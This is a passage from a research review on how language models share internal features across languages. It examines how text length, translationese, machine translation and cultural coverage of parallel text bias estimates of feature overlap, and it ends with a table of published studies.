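Real features are neither independent nor equally common. In Karne's data, about 22 of 16,384 features were active at the last token in one middle layer, so the average feature had a 0.0013 probability of being active. If all features were equally common and independent, unrelated sentences would have an overlap of about 0.0007. The average baseline was 0.13, nearly 200 times higher, which suggests that a small number of very common features produce most of the baseline overlap. In a longer text, these common features soon appear in both languages, while each new rare feature usually appears in only one and lowers the overlap. The table shows how strong the effect of length could be, but its true size has to be measured for each dictionary.

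Because of this, the baseline should come from texts of the same length as the translations. Suppose one study uses 10-token texts and finds an overlap of 0.30 for translations, and another uses 100-token texts and finds 0.60. The second overlap is twice the first, but with the baselines in the table, both are about 26% of the way from the baseline to 1.0.

Length can also distort comparisons between languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some than in others. Karne's original sentences averaged 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. With *p* = 0.01, a feature would respond somewhere in the English text with probability 0.23 and in the Serbian text with probability 0.36. Even if every feature active in English were also active in Serbian, the overlap would be at most about 0.23/0.36 = 0.63. Counting over whole paragraphs could therefore make languages that need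 many tokens per word look less connected to English than they are. Counting only at the last token avoids this problem, since each text contributes one token.

How researchers combine tokens can matter even more than length. Karne found overlaps near 1.0 when summarising sentences by their maximum values. Chance responses can't explain these overlaps, because at the average rate in Karne's data they would produce an overlap of only 0.02 or 0.03 for sentences of this length. Averaging over the tokens kept the effects in the same order but gave erratic results from layer to layer, so Karne used the last token for the main analysis.

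### First sentences and last sentences

Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations for the rise with length. One is spurious activity, where features respond for reasons unrelated to what the text means. Examples are weak responses when the model is uncertain, errors in the dictionary, and features that track position in the text. The other is that the model may use the added context to build a fuller representation of what the text is about, and this representation may be similar across languages.

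To separate the effect of context from that of chance responses, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so chance responses should affect both equally. The last sentences overlapped more, as they should if context matters, because the model has already read the rest of the paragraph.

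The researchers then repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs, and this time the first sentences overlapped more than the last. This is hard to explain by spurious activity, because features that respond to being late in a text, for example, would be active in any two last sentences and should have raised their overlap. Jermyn and Gurnee therefore favour the explanation that the model understands more as the text goes on.

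Context could raise the overlap between translations and lower it between unrelated texts. For example, a paragraph about a damaged bridge might end with "It reopened in May". On its own, that sentence could be about a shop or a school. After the rest of the paragraph, features for bridges may respond to it in both English and French, which raises the overlap between the translations. An unrelated French paragraph about a football club would have activated features for football by its last sentence. That sentence would therefore overlap less with the English one than two vague opening sentences would with each other.

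This is good evidence that context increases the overlap, but it doesn't show that context explains the whole rise with length. The test kept sentence length the same on average, which removed the counting effect without measuring it, so context and counting could both have contributed to the original result. Jermyn and Gurnee also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

First and last sentences may also differ in content, since writers often introduce people and places at the start and refer back to them later. A more direct test would show the model each last sentence twice, once alone and once after the rest of its paragraph, and count features only in that sentence. The words and length would be identical, so any increase in overlap between the languages would have to come from the context. Researchers could measure the counting effect by plotting the overlap between unrelated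 paragraphs against their length, then subtract it from the overlap between translations to see how much of the rise remains.

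## Does translated text make languages look more alike than they are?

In nearly all the parallel text in these studies, one version is a translation of the other, or both are translations of a third text. People who translate into French write somewhat differently from people who compose in French. If translators carry over the form of English sentences, a model may respond to that form in both versions, and researchers may mistake this for a response to shared meaning.

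### The marks that translation leaves

In 1986, Martin Gellerstam compared texts originally written in Swedish with Swedish translations of English texts. Some words and constructions appeared more or less often in the translations than in the original Swedish, even though the translations weren't bad. He called this translationese. *On the Features of Translationese* (Volansky, 2012) describes it as a compromise between fidelity to the source and fluency in the target language.

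Researchers usually divide translationese into four tendencies. Interference means that translators carry over patterns from the source language. Simplification means that they use less varied words and simpler sentences. Explicitation means that they spell out what the source leaves implicit, for example by adding "but" or "therefore". Normalisation means that they follow the conventions of the target language more closely than its own writers do.

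Interference is easy to see in an invented example. A translator could turn the French sentence "La chambre de l'invité était vide" into either of these:

- The room of the guest was empty.
- The guest's room was empty.

Both are grammatical and mean the same thing, but the first keeps the French order. Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner found this tendency in professional translations in *Found in Translation* (2017). Phrases like "the room of the guest" are most common in English translated from Slavic and Baltic languages, less common in translations from Romance languages, and least common in translations from Germanic ones.

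### How easily can software recognise a translation?

Rabinovich and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original text from translated text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. The text came from speeches in the European Parliament, where professionals translate into their native language. To keep the classifiers from relying on topic, the researchers gave them only grammatical information, such as how often an article, a noun and a preposition appear in a row. Classifiers using these sequences of three word classes were right 97.6% of the time in English and 98.4% in French, compared with 50% for guessing.

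A classifier could also often identify the source language. Given 1,000 tokens of translated English, it chose correctly among 14 source languages 76% of the time, compared with 7% by guessing. For translations into French, the figure was 49%, so traces of the original language remained even though the translators had worked from English versions of the speeches.

Rabinovich and colleagues conclude that interference is the dominant mark of translation. Earlier work by Koppel and Ordan, which Volansky reviews, supports this. They trained a classifier to recognize English translated from one language, then tested it on English translated from another. Accuracy was at least 84.5% between French, Italian and Spanish, but about 56% when they trained on translations from Finnish and tested on translations from Italian or Spanish. If all translators simplified and explained in the same way, the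 source language would matter much less. Any effect of translationese on feature overlap may therefore differ between language pairs.

A classifier can identify translated text accurately even if each sentence shows only weak signs of translation. Suppose a common word appears 50 times per 1,000 words in original text and 60 times in translations. In 2,000 words, the expected counts are 100 and 120, with chance variation of about 10, so the difference is fairly clear. In a 21-word sentence, the average length in FLORES, the expected counts are 1.05 and 1.26, with chance variation of about 1, which is much larger than the difference. A classifier can combine hundreds of these weak clues over a long text, but a study of feature overlap in single sentences has only a few.

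### Do language models respond to these marks?

The classifiers used indicators that researchers had chosen. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, instead trained small language models on translated text and looked at what they learned. A Gemma model had translated the text into English from web pages in 24 languages. Each language model had 125 million parameters and was trained on 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of text translated from a single source language. For comparison, Kunz also trained models on original English.

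Kunz measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the original English of the FLORES+ news sentences, the larger original-English model scored 11.8, and the best model trained on a full gigabyte of translations scored 13.3. Kunz also tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one containing an error. The larger original-English model preferred the correct sentence about 75% of the time. The model trained on translations from Swedish came closest, at 74%, and the lowest score among models with a full gigabyte of text was 69%, for Javanese. The models with a full gigabyte did better on grammar when the source language was closer to English in its syntax (a correlation of 0.61), but those with 100 megabytes showed no such pattern.

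Kunz then tested each model on English translated from the other source languages. Models tended to have lower perplexity when the two source languages had similar syntax, which suggests that translations from similar languages resemble each other in ways that affect a model. But the correlations were only about −0.25 and −0.23, so similarity accounts for about 5 or 6% of the variation. Some of that may come from the content of the texts. Text translated from Telugu, for example, contained nearly twice as many names of people as the original English, and models trained on translations from neighbouring languages, such as Kannada and Tamil, handled it better than most. Kunz acknowledges that the study doesn't separate the grammar of the source language from other properties of the text.

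These results show that translated text can change what a model learns, but not which features respond to translated text or whether those features also respond to the source text.

### Human, machine and edited translations

Professional translators leave clear traces in their texts even when native speakers edit them, as at the European Parliament. Kunz cites earlier findings of further problems in machine translation, which has less varied sentence structures than human translation and loses some of the richness of original vocabulary and grammar. Older systems often followed the source very closely, while large language models tend to translate more freely, so a single correction for machine translation would be misleading. According to *How Human is Machine Translationese?* (2020), the properties of machine-translated text also depend on the system's training data and the text being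 translated.

The difficulty of a text may affect human translations too. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes that translationese reflects the mental effort of translating. If so, a sentence from a children's book might show less translationese than a long sentence from a news report, even if the same person translated both.

Editing a machine translation doesn't necessarily make it read like original text. Antonio Toral called edited machine translation "an exacerbated translationese" in the title of a 2019 paper, which Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) cite in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*. Karne's Serbian and Russian paraphrases are also edited machine translations, since Claude translated them and native speakers corrected them. The native speakers had no reason to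 rewrite a sentence that was already acceptable.

Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier for each language to tell human originals from human translations, again using texts mostly from the European Parliament. They then tested the classifiers on translations by two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and on speeches that these models wrote directly in German or Spanish. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the classifiers labelled as translated.

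| Language | Translated by Gemini | Translated by Llama | Written by Gemini | Written by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100% | 100% | 60% | 38% |
| Spanish | 100% | 95% | 57% | 35% |

The classifiers had learned only from human translations, so translations by language models must have much in common with human ones. The percentages depend on the data, though. With a stricter collection of speeches by confirmed native speakers only, the classifier labelled 76% of Gemini's German translations and 61% of Llama's as translated. It was still nearly 97% accurate on human text, so the models' German translations were harder to recognise than human ones. Either they were more natural, or they differed from original German in ways that human translations don't.

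The result for the models' own German is perhaps more surprising, because they weren't translating anything. Some of the difference from human German may come from machine writing in general, since the English classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated. With the stricter data, however, it labelled little or none of the English that way, and the share labelled as translated remained clearly higher for German.

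Valentini and colleagues looked at which words distinguished translated German from original German. The word "auch" (also) was a strong sign of original German, and "äußerst" (extremely) was a sign of translation. The models mostly avoided overusing "äußerst", but their use of "auch" was closer to that of translators. A native speaker who read single sentences labelled none of Gemini's German as translated, but probably saw only seven or eight sentences from each model. The classifiers had about 2,000 tokens to work with, whereas a single sentence can't show whether a writer uses "auch" too rarely.

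Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may process German partly through English, or that they may imitate translated text in their training data. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, translated text on the web may have taught the models to represent German and English more similarly than they otherwise would. Those features would really be shared, so researchers would be right to count them. Translationese in the test material, however, can change the estimate without any change in the model.

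### The argument that translation raises the overlap

A translator who follows the source closely keeps its clause order, the order in which it introduces information, and much of its punctuation. If some features respond to these properties, they will be active in both texts, and the overlap will be higher than if two people had each expressed the same idea in their own way.

There is strong evidence that translators keep the form of the source. Classifiers can identify a translation's source language from grammar alone, which they couldn't do if translators always started afresh. Volansky quotes Eskola's summary that translations tend to "over-represent features that have straightforward translation equivalents" (here "features" means properties of language, not directions in a model). The FLORES guidelines probably strengthened this tendency by penalising unnecessary changes to English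 word order.

Good evidence also suggests that a model's features respond to form. Brinkmann and colleagues found features for tense and number that several languages share. Karne found that rewording a sentence changed some of its active features, but that comparison was within English. Translation can raise the overlap only if some of the effect of wording persists across languages.

Karne's material would allow a good test of this. Each Russian paraphrase is a translation of an English paraphrase, so researchers could compare it with both that paraphrase and the original English sentence. The Russian text, the languages and the intended meaning would be the same in both comparisons. If the overlap was higher with the English paraphrase, the difference would come from wording that the translation had preserved.

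Keeping the form of the source text makes languages look more alike than they are only if it also makes the translation differ from ordinary writing. French and English naturally use much the same word order in "The train was late", so a French translator who keeps that order adds nothing artificial. The bias should be larger where French writers would usually build the sentence differently but could also follow the English. A translator into Japanese often has to change the order, so there may be less of the English form left to preserve.

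The unrelated-text baseline removes only part of this effect. If the baseline pairs an English sentence with an unrelated French translation, the French still reflects translators' general habits, such as a preference for common constructions, so subtracting the baseline removes any overlap from those habits. But the unrelated French sentence doesn't follow the clause order or punctuation of the English sentence, so any overlap from these remains.

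Whether to call that remainder a bias depends on the question. Close translations are the right choice for studying how a model handles the same content in nearly the same form. But to learn how similarly it handles English and French as people write them, researchers need to know how much of the overlap comes from the translator's choices.

### The argument that translation lowers the overlap

Translations can also contain things that the source lacks. Suppose an English text reads "He was tired. He kept working", and the French translator adds "mais" (but) between the sentences. A feature for contrast may then respond to the French text but not the English. The feature might also respond to the contrast implied in the English, in which case the added word would make no difference.

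Simplifying a text in translation can remove meaning. If a translator replaces "gaunt" with a word that only means "thin", features for illness or hunger may no longer respond. A mistranslation can remove much more. If a translation is awkward, features for unusual or badly written text might respond to it but not to the source.

These changes affect the Jaccard index by different amounts. Take an English text and a French text with 20 active features each, of which they share 10, so the overlap is 10/30 = 0.33. If interference turns one unshared French feature into a shared one, the overlap rises to 11/29 = 0.38. Adding four unshared features to the French text would bring the overlap back to 11/33 = 0.33. But a bad translation would cancel the increase by replacing just one shared feature with an unrelated one. Lost meaning should therefore matter more than a few added connecting words.

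How often translators lose meaning depends on the language. About a quarter of the Jinghpaw sentences that Taguchi and colleagues checked had critical errors, but careful translations into French or Spanish should have far fewer. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about machine translation. The study used SAE features from a Gemma 2 model to detect toxic comments in several languages, in the original texts and in English translations. At a middle layer, the classifier scored 0.794 on the original texts and 0.798 on the translations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Translation evidently didn't remove the features that the classifier needed, although a classifier can detect an insult even when the translation loses much of the sentence's meaning.

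The idea that translations activate features for odd text has weaker support. Verma and colleagues found low overlap for romanised text, but that text was far stranger than a normal translation. Models are also trained on a lot of translated text. Kunz cites research finding that much web text is machine-translated, especially in smaller languages. Given the German that the models themselves write, there is little reason to think that competent translations into German would be unusual input for them.

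Good translations between large languages seem more likely to raise estimates of feature overlap than to lower them, because interference from the source language is the best-documented mark of translation and serious loss of meaning should be rare. For small languages with poor translations, the loss of meaning could easily lower the estimate more than similar form raises it. Nobody has measured either effect on feature overlap, so we don't know whether the bias in French is 0.01 or 0.10.

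There is better evidence on how translation affects benchmarks. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which translation artefacts inflated scores and changed the ranking of systems. But a model can answer a translated question more easily without using more of the same features across languages, so these results don't show whether translation raises or lowers estimates of feature sharing.

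### When a language model is the translator

Lindsey and colleagues used Claude to translate the English paragraphs for their French and Chinese comparisons and measured overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Apart from the general concern about translationese, Claude may produce French phrasings that a Claude model already represents much like the English.

The antonym study suggests how translated text could make languages look more alike. In that study, shared features for "large" led to the French word "grand". If similar features guide a translation, they should favour words strongly connected to them. When a related model later reads those words, the same features may respond strongly.

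Suppose a phrase has three good French translations, whose feature overlaps with the English inside Claude are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The average overlap is 0.40 if human translators choose each one equally often, but 0.50 if Claude always chooses the first. A native speaker who checks for errors won't detect this difference, because all three translations are correct. The unrelated-text baseline won't remove it either, because an unrelated paragraph was translated from different English phrases.

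This is only a possibility. Claude might choose a phrasing because it is common in French, and common phrasings might not be especially similar to the English inside the model. If Claude also translates more freely than a person who follows the English closely, its translations could have less interference from English and a lower overlap. The concern is smaller in Karne's study, where Claude translated the paraphrases but Karne measured the features of Gemma and Llama. Some concern remains because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may have similar preferences.

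Researchers could test for it by having two models translate the same paragraphs and measuring the overlap in both models. These are invented results:

| Features measured in | Claude's translations | Gemma's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemma | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The first row alone doesn't prove anything, because Claude's translations might simply be more literal. If that were the whole explanation, they should also have a higher overlap inside Gemma. Subtracting the difference in Gemma from the difference in Claude removes what the two models have in common:

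$$(0.50-0.46)-(0.42-0.43)=0.05$$

A result above zero across many paragraphs would mean that each model's features match the source better when that model wrote the translation. Adding professional translations would show whether both models also differ from human translators.

### Measuring the effect directly

A brief search found no study that compares features on original, human-translated and machine-translated versions of the same material. The closest is by Gallifant and colleagues, who trained classifiers to detect toxic text and took the 20 most useful features for each. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the features for each language's original texts and those for English, and between the features for the same original texts and those for the translated data. The two overlaps were 0.21 and 0.20 for Spanish, and both were 0.06 for Chinese.

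The result is compatible with translation having a substantial effect on the features that respond to a particular sentence and its translation. One might expect a higher overlap with the translated data if translation made the texts much more alike inside the model, but each comparison uses only 20 features, which a classifier selected over a whole dataset for one task. An overlap of 0.06 means that about two of the 20 are the same.

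A better experiment would include text that nobody has translated. Researchers could give two English writers and two French writers the same short list of facts, about a bridge closure for example, and ask each for a paragraph in their own language. The English and French paragraphs would have much the same content, but no translator would have copied the form of one into the other.

Independent writers also differ in what they emphasise, which lowers the overlap even within one language. This is why the experiment needs two writers in each. Let *J* be the overlap between two paragraphs and *u* the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same languages. The share of the within-English overlap that remains when the language changes is

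$$R = \frac{J(\text{English}_1,\text{French}_1)-u_{\text{English–French}}}{J(\text{English}_1,\text{English}_2)-u_{\text{English–English}}}$$

Suppose the overlap is 0.30 between the English and French writers and 0.45 between the two English writers, with baselines of 0.13 and 0.20. Then *R* is 0.17/0.25 = 0.68. To calculate the same fraction for translations, researchers could replace the French paragraph with a translation of the first English one, and the second English paragraph with a paraphrase of the first. If the overlaps were then 0.48 and 0.63, with the same baselines, the fraction would be 0.35/0.43 = 0.81. In this invented example, translations would make the languages look more alike than independent writing does.

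A study could compare kinds of translation by having a professional, an older translation system and a language model translate the same paragraphs, then having an editor correct a copy of each machine translation. Because the source text would be the same, differences in feature overlap would come from how each translation was made.

The translators should also work both from English into French and from French into English. If the English is always original and the French is always translated, a feature for translated style could look like a feature for French. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that differences in a model's activity between parallel texts come mainly from the language, and uses averages over such texts to find a direction for each language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares English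 sentences with their translations, using 1,000 pairs per language, and selects the features with the largest average difference. Mistaking translated style for language is unlikely to matter much when researchers keep only the three strongest features, as in the second study, but it could matter when they keep hundreds or average the model's whole activity.

With translations in both directions, researchers can separate the two effects. Let *L* be how much more active a feature is in French than in English, and *T* how much translation adds to its activity in either language. The average differences are

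$$\text{translated French} - \text{original English} = L + T$$

$$\text{original French} - \text{translated English} = L - T$$

If these differences are 5 and 3, then *L* is 4 and *T* is 1. The calculation assumes that translation has the same effect on the feature in both languages. This assumption is more plausible for a general habit, such as adding connecting words, than for interference, which brings French patterns into English and English patterns into French.

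Researchers could try a cheaper version with existing text. The records of the Canadian Parliament contain original speeches in English and French, with translations both ways. Volansky describes a study in which Kurokawa and colleagues trained translation systems on these records. Both English-to-French and French-to-English systems worked better when trained on text that had been translated in the same direction. The records couldn't replace commissioned paragraphs, because they cover mainly politics and may have been in a model's training data. But researchers could use them to check whether the overlap changes with the direction of translation before paying anyone to write new text.

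## What is missed when the material comes from one culture?

The FLORES sentences come from English articles, so the Hausa and Japanese versions cover topics that English-speaking writers chose. Even a correct translation can describe something foreign to its readers. Translated texts also leave out concepts that have no close equivalent in the source language and that its writers rarely mention.

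### Correct but foreign

Suppose an American writes about a Thanksgiving dinner and a translator accurately translates the text into Japanese. Features for American holidays may activate on both versions. A Japanese writer asked to describe a holiday meal would more likely choose New Year, and features for Japan might activate instead. Parallel text therefore holds the culture fixed along with the meaning. Comparing the two versions can show that English and Japanese share features for American holidays, but it doesn't test any features for Japanese holidays.

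Foreign content could also lower the overlap. If a model was trained on little Japanese text about Thanksgiving, a Japanese passage about the holiday may not activate features for things that English text associates with it, such as football. We don't know which effect is larger.

To test whether a text's culture of origin affects the estimate, researchers could translate an English article about Thanksgiving into Japanese and a Japanese article about New Year into English, then compare the feature overlap between each article and its translation. Because the direction of translation would also differ, they would need to measure its effect separately, using articles on something equally familiar in both countries, such as rain, translated in both directions.

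### Concepts without an equivalent

In their concept-patching study, Dumas and colleagues name one concept they did not test, the German "Waldeinsamkeit", which they define as the feeling of solitude and connectedness to nature when alone in the woods. *Beyond English*, which discusses how psychologists analyse text across languages, gives other words that are hard to translate, including Russian "toska" and Portuguese "saudade".

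A list of translated words leaves such concepts out, and this can bias the result. In an invented example, 80% of a language's concepts have equivalents in English, and the model shares 60% of the features for these concepts between the two languages. For the other 20% of concepts, it shares only 10%. The true average is

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 50\%$$

Parallel material covers only the first group, so it gives 60%. A longer list doesn't help if every word on it comes from the same 80%. In general, the overestimate is

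$$m\,(s_{\text{translatable}} - s_{\text{missing}})$$

where *m* is the fraction of concepts that are missing and each *s* is the share of features in common for that group. Here it is 0.2 × 50, or 10 percentage points.

The real figure could be much smaller. Concepts that make up 20% of a dictionary might make up only 2% of what people write, and if we weight concepts by use, the overestimate falls to 1 point. The 10% in the example may also be too low, because a language can describe things it has no word for. "Waldeinsamkeit", for instance, consists of the German words for forest and loneliness, and features for both could respond to an English description of the feeling.

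For the same reason, sentences exclude fewer concepts than word lists do. FLORES translators had to write something for every English sentence, so the dataset includes English concepts with no Hausa equivalent, even if some translations were clumsy, as with "Planned Parenthood". It still leaves out Hausa concepts with no English equivalent, because every sentence was first written in English. Collections that start from several languages, such as BOUQuET, should miss fewer such concepts.

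### Translatable words are not equally equivalent

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, studied 1,010 concepts that are in principle highly translatable and found large differences in how well the words for them match across 41 languages. The example leaves out such differences because it treats a concept as either translatable or not.

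They used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which give similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. For each word, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in one language and translated them. They then calculated the correlation between the word's similarities to those neighbours in the two languages. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

English "beautiful", for instance, is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). French "beau" is much less close to their French translations (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), which lowers the alignment.

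| Words | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| The best-aligned words, mainly for numbers, time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53, which makes 0.53 a more realistic reference than a perfect score. By that standard, "food" and "dog" match fairly well across languages, but "feather" doesn't.

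Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar customs, even after the researchers accounted for shared history and distance. The link was strongest for words about food and drink. Culture may not be the whole explanation. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* compared 53 languages and found that climate explains some differences that the usual social and cultural factors do not.

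These studies measure how people use words, not which features respond inside a language model. Still, they suggest that the choice of words could change an estimate of shared features even if every translation is correct. A list of words for numbers and relatives would probably give a higher overlap between languages than a list of words for common objects.

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages, which weakens the case for testing words for things one can picture. Verbs, prepositions and conjunctions, which lists of nouns leave out, aligned worst. People also don't always agree on what to call a pictured object. In one dataset, every Spanish speaker shown a clothes hanger said "percha" and 77% of English speakers said "hanger", but only 33% of Italian speakers gave the most common Italian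 answer.

### Tests written in the language itself

Researchers who compare models by their scores must also choose between translated and native material. Thellmann and colleagues asked whether a translated English test can replace one written in the language itself. They ran 29 models on DeepL translations of MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and on native tests in five languages, which gave seven pairings of translated and native tests.

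GPT-5.2 labeled a question as culturally sensitive if it needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. The labels matched the majority view of three native speakers for 90.6% of a sample of 500 questions, and most of the mistakes were questions wrongly labeled as sensitive. In Global-MMLU, a version of the English test with cultural labels, 27.8% of questions are culturally sensitive. In the native tests, the share ranges from 14.3% for Skolprov to 97.8% for SwedishFacts.

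The researchers compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests rank every model in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A value of 0.89 means that the tests rank about 94% of all pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about 76%.

| Native test | Language | Content | Agreement with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
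| Exam-ET | Estonian | School exams | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | Exam questions | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | Culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | Exam questions | 0.72 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | Swedish people and events | 0.51 |

Cultural content alone can't explain the differences, because 95.4% of the Danish citizenship questions are culturally sensitive and agreement on that test is still 0.82. SwedishFacts is also the only test in which models write an answer instead of choosing one. Agreement was no better on its culturally neutral questions (0.50), which might suggest that the format explains this, but there are only about 28 such questions.

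Strong models tend to do well on any test, so the rankings could agree for that reason alone. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and reading ability in the language. It helped reliably in four pairings and less reliably in two, but made no significant difference for SwedishFacts.

All of these results concern test scores rather than features. A model could use the same features for a Swedish politician in Swedish and English text and still fail the test because it knows very few Swedish politicians. Low agreement between tests therefore isn't evidence that languages share few features. Feature researchers can infer that translated material may represent some native material well and other material badly, and that they can't tell which without trying both.

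### Looking for culture inside a model

Parallel text changes the language and keeps the culture fixed. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse, using English multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They then excluded neurons that also mattered for simple reading questions whose answer was a country named in the passage, because those neurons might respond only to country names.

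Fewer than 1% of neurons contributed to answering cultural questions in general. Switching these off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30%, with little effect on most general language tests. The researchers had picked the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but switching them off also lowered scores on questions about family, education and holidays. They also found neurons tied to particular cultures, which supported knowledge of related cultures too.

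Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used 69 datasets for six cultures, including proverbs, poems and statements about values. They picked the neurons whose response rates differed most between cultures, then removed any that also responded selectively to the matching language in Wikipedia text. On average, 56.7% of the selected neurons remained. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models encode culture partly separately from language.

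That conclusion is plausible, but Wikipedia is a poor control for proverbs and poems. A neuron that responds to informal Persian might not be unusually active on Persian Wikipedia, and the method would then classify it as a neuron for Persian culture.

Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron was common to all six cultures. Their method almost guarantees this result, because it keeps only neurons that respond unevenly across cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues instead selected neurons by their contribution to answers, and found some that contributed across many cultures.

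Yamamoto and colleagues object to any use of response rates, because every word of a Persian sentence is Persian but perhaps only one relates to Persian culture. The same objection applies to counting features at the last token of a sentence, where a model may no longer represent a dish or custom mentioned earlier.

### Comparing languages without translations

Neither of those studies measured feature overlap. To measure it with text written independently in each language, researchers need to match the texts by something other than shared meaning. They can label a property, such as past tense, find the features associated with it in each language, and compare those features.

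Brinkmann and colleagues did this for grammar. Their sentences came from 23 of the languages in Universal Dependencies, a collection in which every word has grammatical labels. Because they compared the features for a grammatical property rather than for a particular sentence, the French and Turkish sentences did not have to be translations of each other. They used FLORES only to show examples of how changing a feature affects a translation.

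One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap between languages was as high as 50%, whereas the multilingual features for two different properties, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 13.9% on average.

This method also has a selection effect, because Brinkmann and colleagues kept only properties with labels in at least six languages. They found more overlap for properties that occur in more languages. If the same is true of other concepts, leaving out those found in few languages would raise the estimate, as in the invented example. But a finding about grammar is weak evidence about words like "saudade".

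Slang depends more on culture than grammar does. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences from sources such as forums, song lyrics and social media. Each test word had a literal and a slang meaning, like "sick" in "I'm sick" and "my car looks sick". In a Gemma 2 model, they ranked SAE features by how much more often each one activated on the slang use than on the literal use, and kept the top 100 for each language.

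| Features in the top 100 for | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three languages | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two languages | 32 | 30 |
| Only one language | 209 | 210 |

At layer 9, the overlap between two languages ranges from 8% for English and Hebrew to 14% for Hebrew and Russian. The small group of features common to all three languages is unlikely to be a coincidence, because when the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7. Changing the activity of the common features also made the model's writing more or less formal, even in six languages that were not used to find them.

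The low overlap doesn't prove that languages share slang less than grammar. The study used 130 English words but only 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian ones, and the lists weren't translations of each other. A feature for the slang meaning of one Russian word could easily reach the Russian top 100, and there would be no reason to expect it in the English one.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) found a similar mixture for toxic language. The paper identified the most useful features separately in each language, and the overlap varied between language pairs. The languages shared enough features, particularly in the middle layers, that those found in English helped detect toxic text in other languages.

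### When translatable text is the right choice

A good reply to much of this is that testing whether a shared meaning has a shared representation requires texts with the same meaning. We would learn very little about language from a low overlap between an American's account of Thanksgiving and a Japanese account of New Year.

The same goes for finding features of a language. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* selects only three features per model. If the German sentences had been about Germany and the Japanese ones about Japan, one of the three might have tracked the country instead of the language.

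In the invented example, 60% is the correct figure for how much the model shares across concepts that both languages have, while 50% is the figure for everything that speakers of one language talk about. Researchers can't measure the second with parallel text, and they go wrong only if they present the first figure as the second.

The reply is weaker where meanings match only partly. *Beyond English* cites research finding that English "anger" is mainly associated with rage, while its equivalents are closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to pride in Austronesian languages. A model that used exactly the same features for all of these words would show perfect overlap but miss differences that matter to speakers.

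Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western biases may spread through shared concepts in this way, and Brinkmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about grammar. A high overlap could therefore mean that a model represents what the words have in common, or that it applies the English word's associations to all of them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could check whether features for envy also respond to the Nakh-Daghestanian words for anger.

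## Why do published estimates differ, and do they rise with model size?

Published figures for how much languages share inside a model range from about 0.02% to more than 80%. Most describe the features of a finished model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead followed features through the training of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads rather than features.

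| Study | Model | Test material | Languages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | FLORES+, PAWS-X and XNLI | 15 | Very common features that belong to two or more languages | 503 of about 2 million |
| *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | Small models trained for the study | The models' training text | 5 | Share of a language's common features that English also has | 77%, rising to 84% with more English in training |
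| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 100 FLORES sentences | 10 | Features much more active in one language | No overall share |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen models | Toxic and harmless text | Several | Features that best detect toxic text in each language | Varies between pairs of languages |
| Bayazit and colleagues | BLOOM 1B, at four stages of training | Pairs of correct and incorrect sentences | Several | Ten most influential features at each stage | No overall share |
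| Karne | Gemma 3 27B | FLORES+ sentences and corrected machine paraphrases | English, Russian | Jaccard index at the last token | 0.39, with a baseline of 0.13 |
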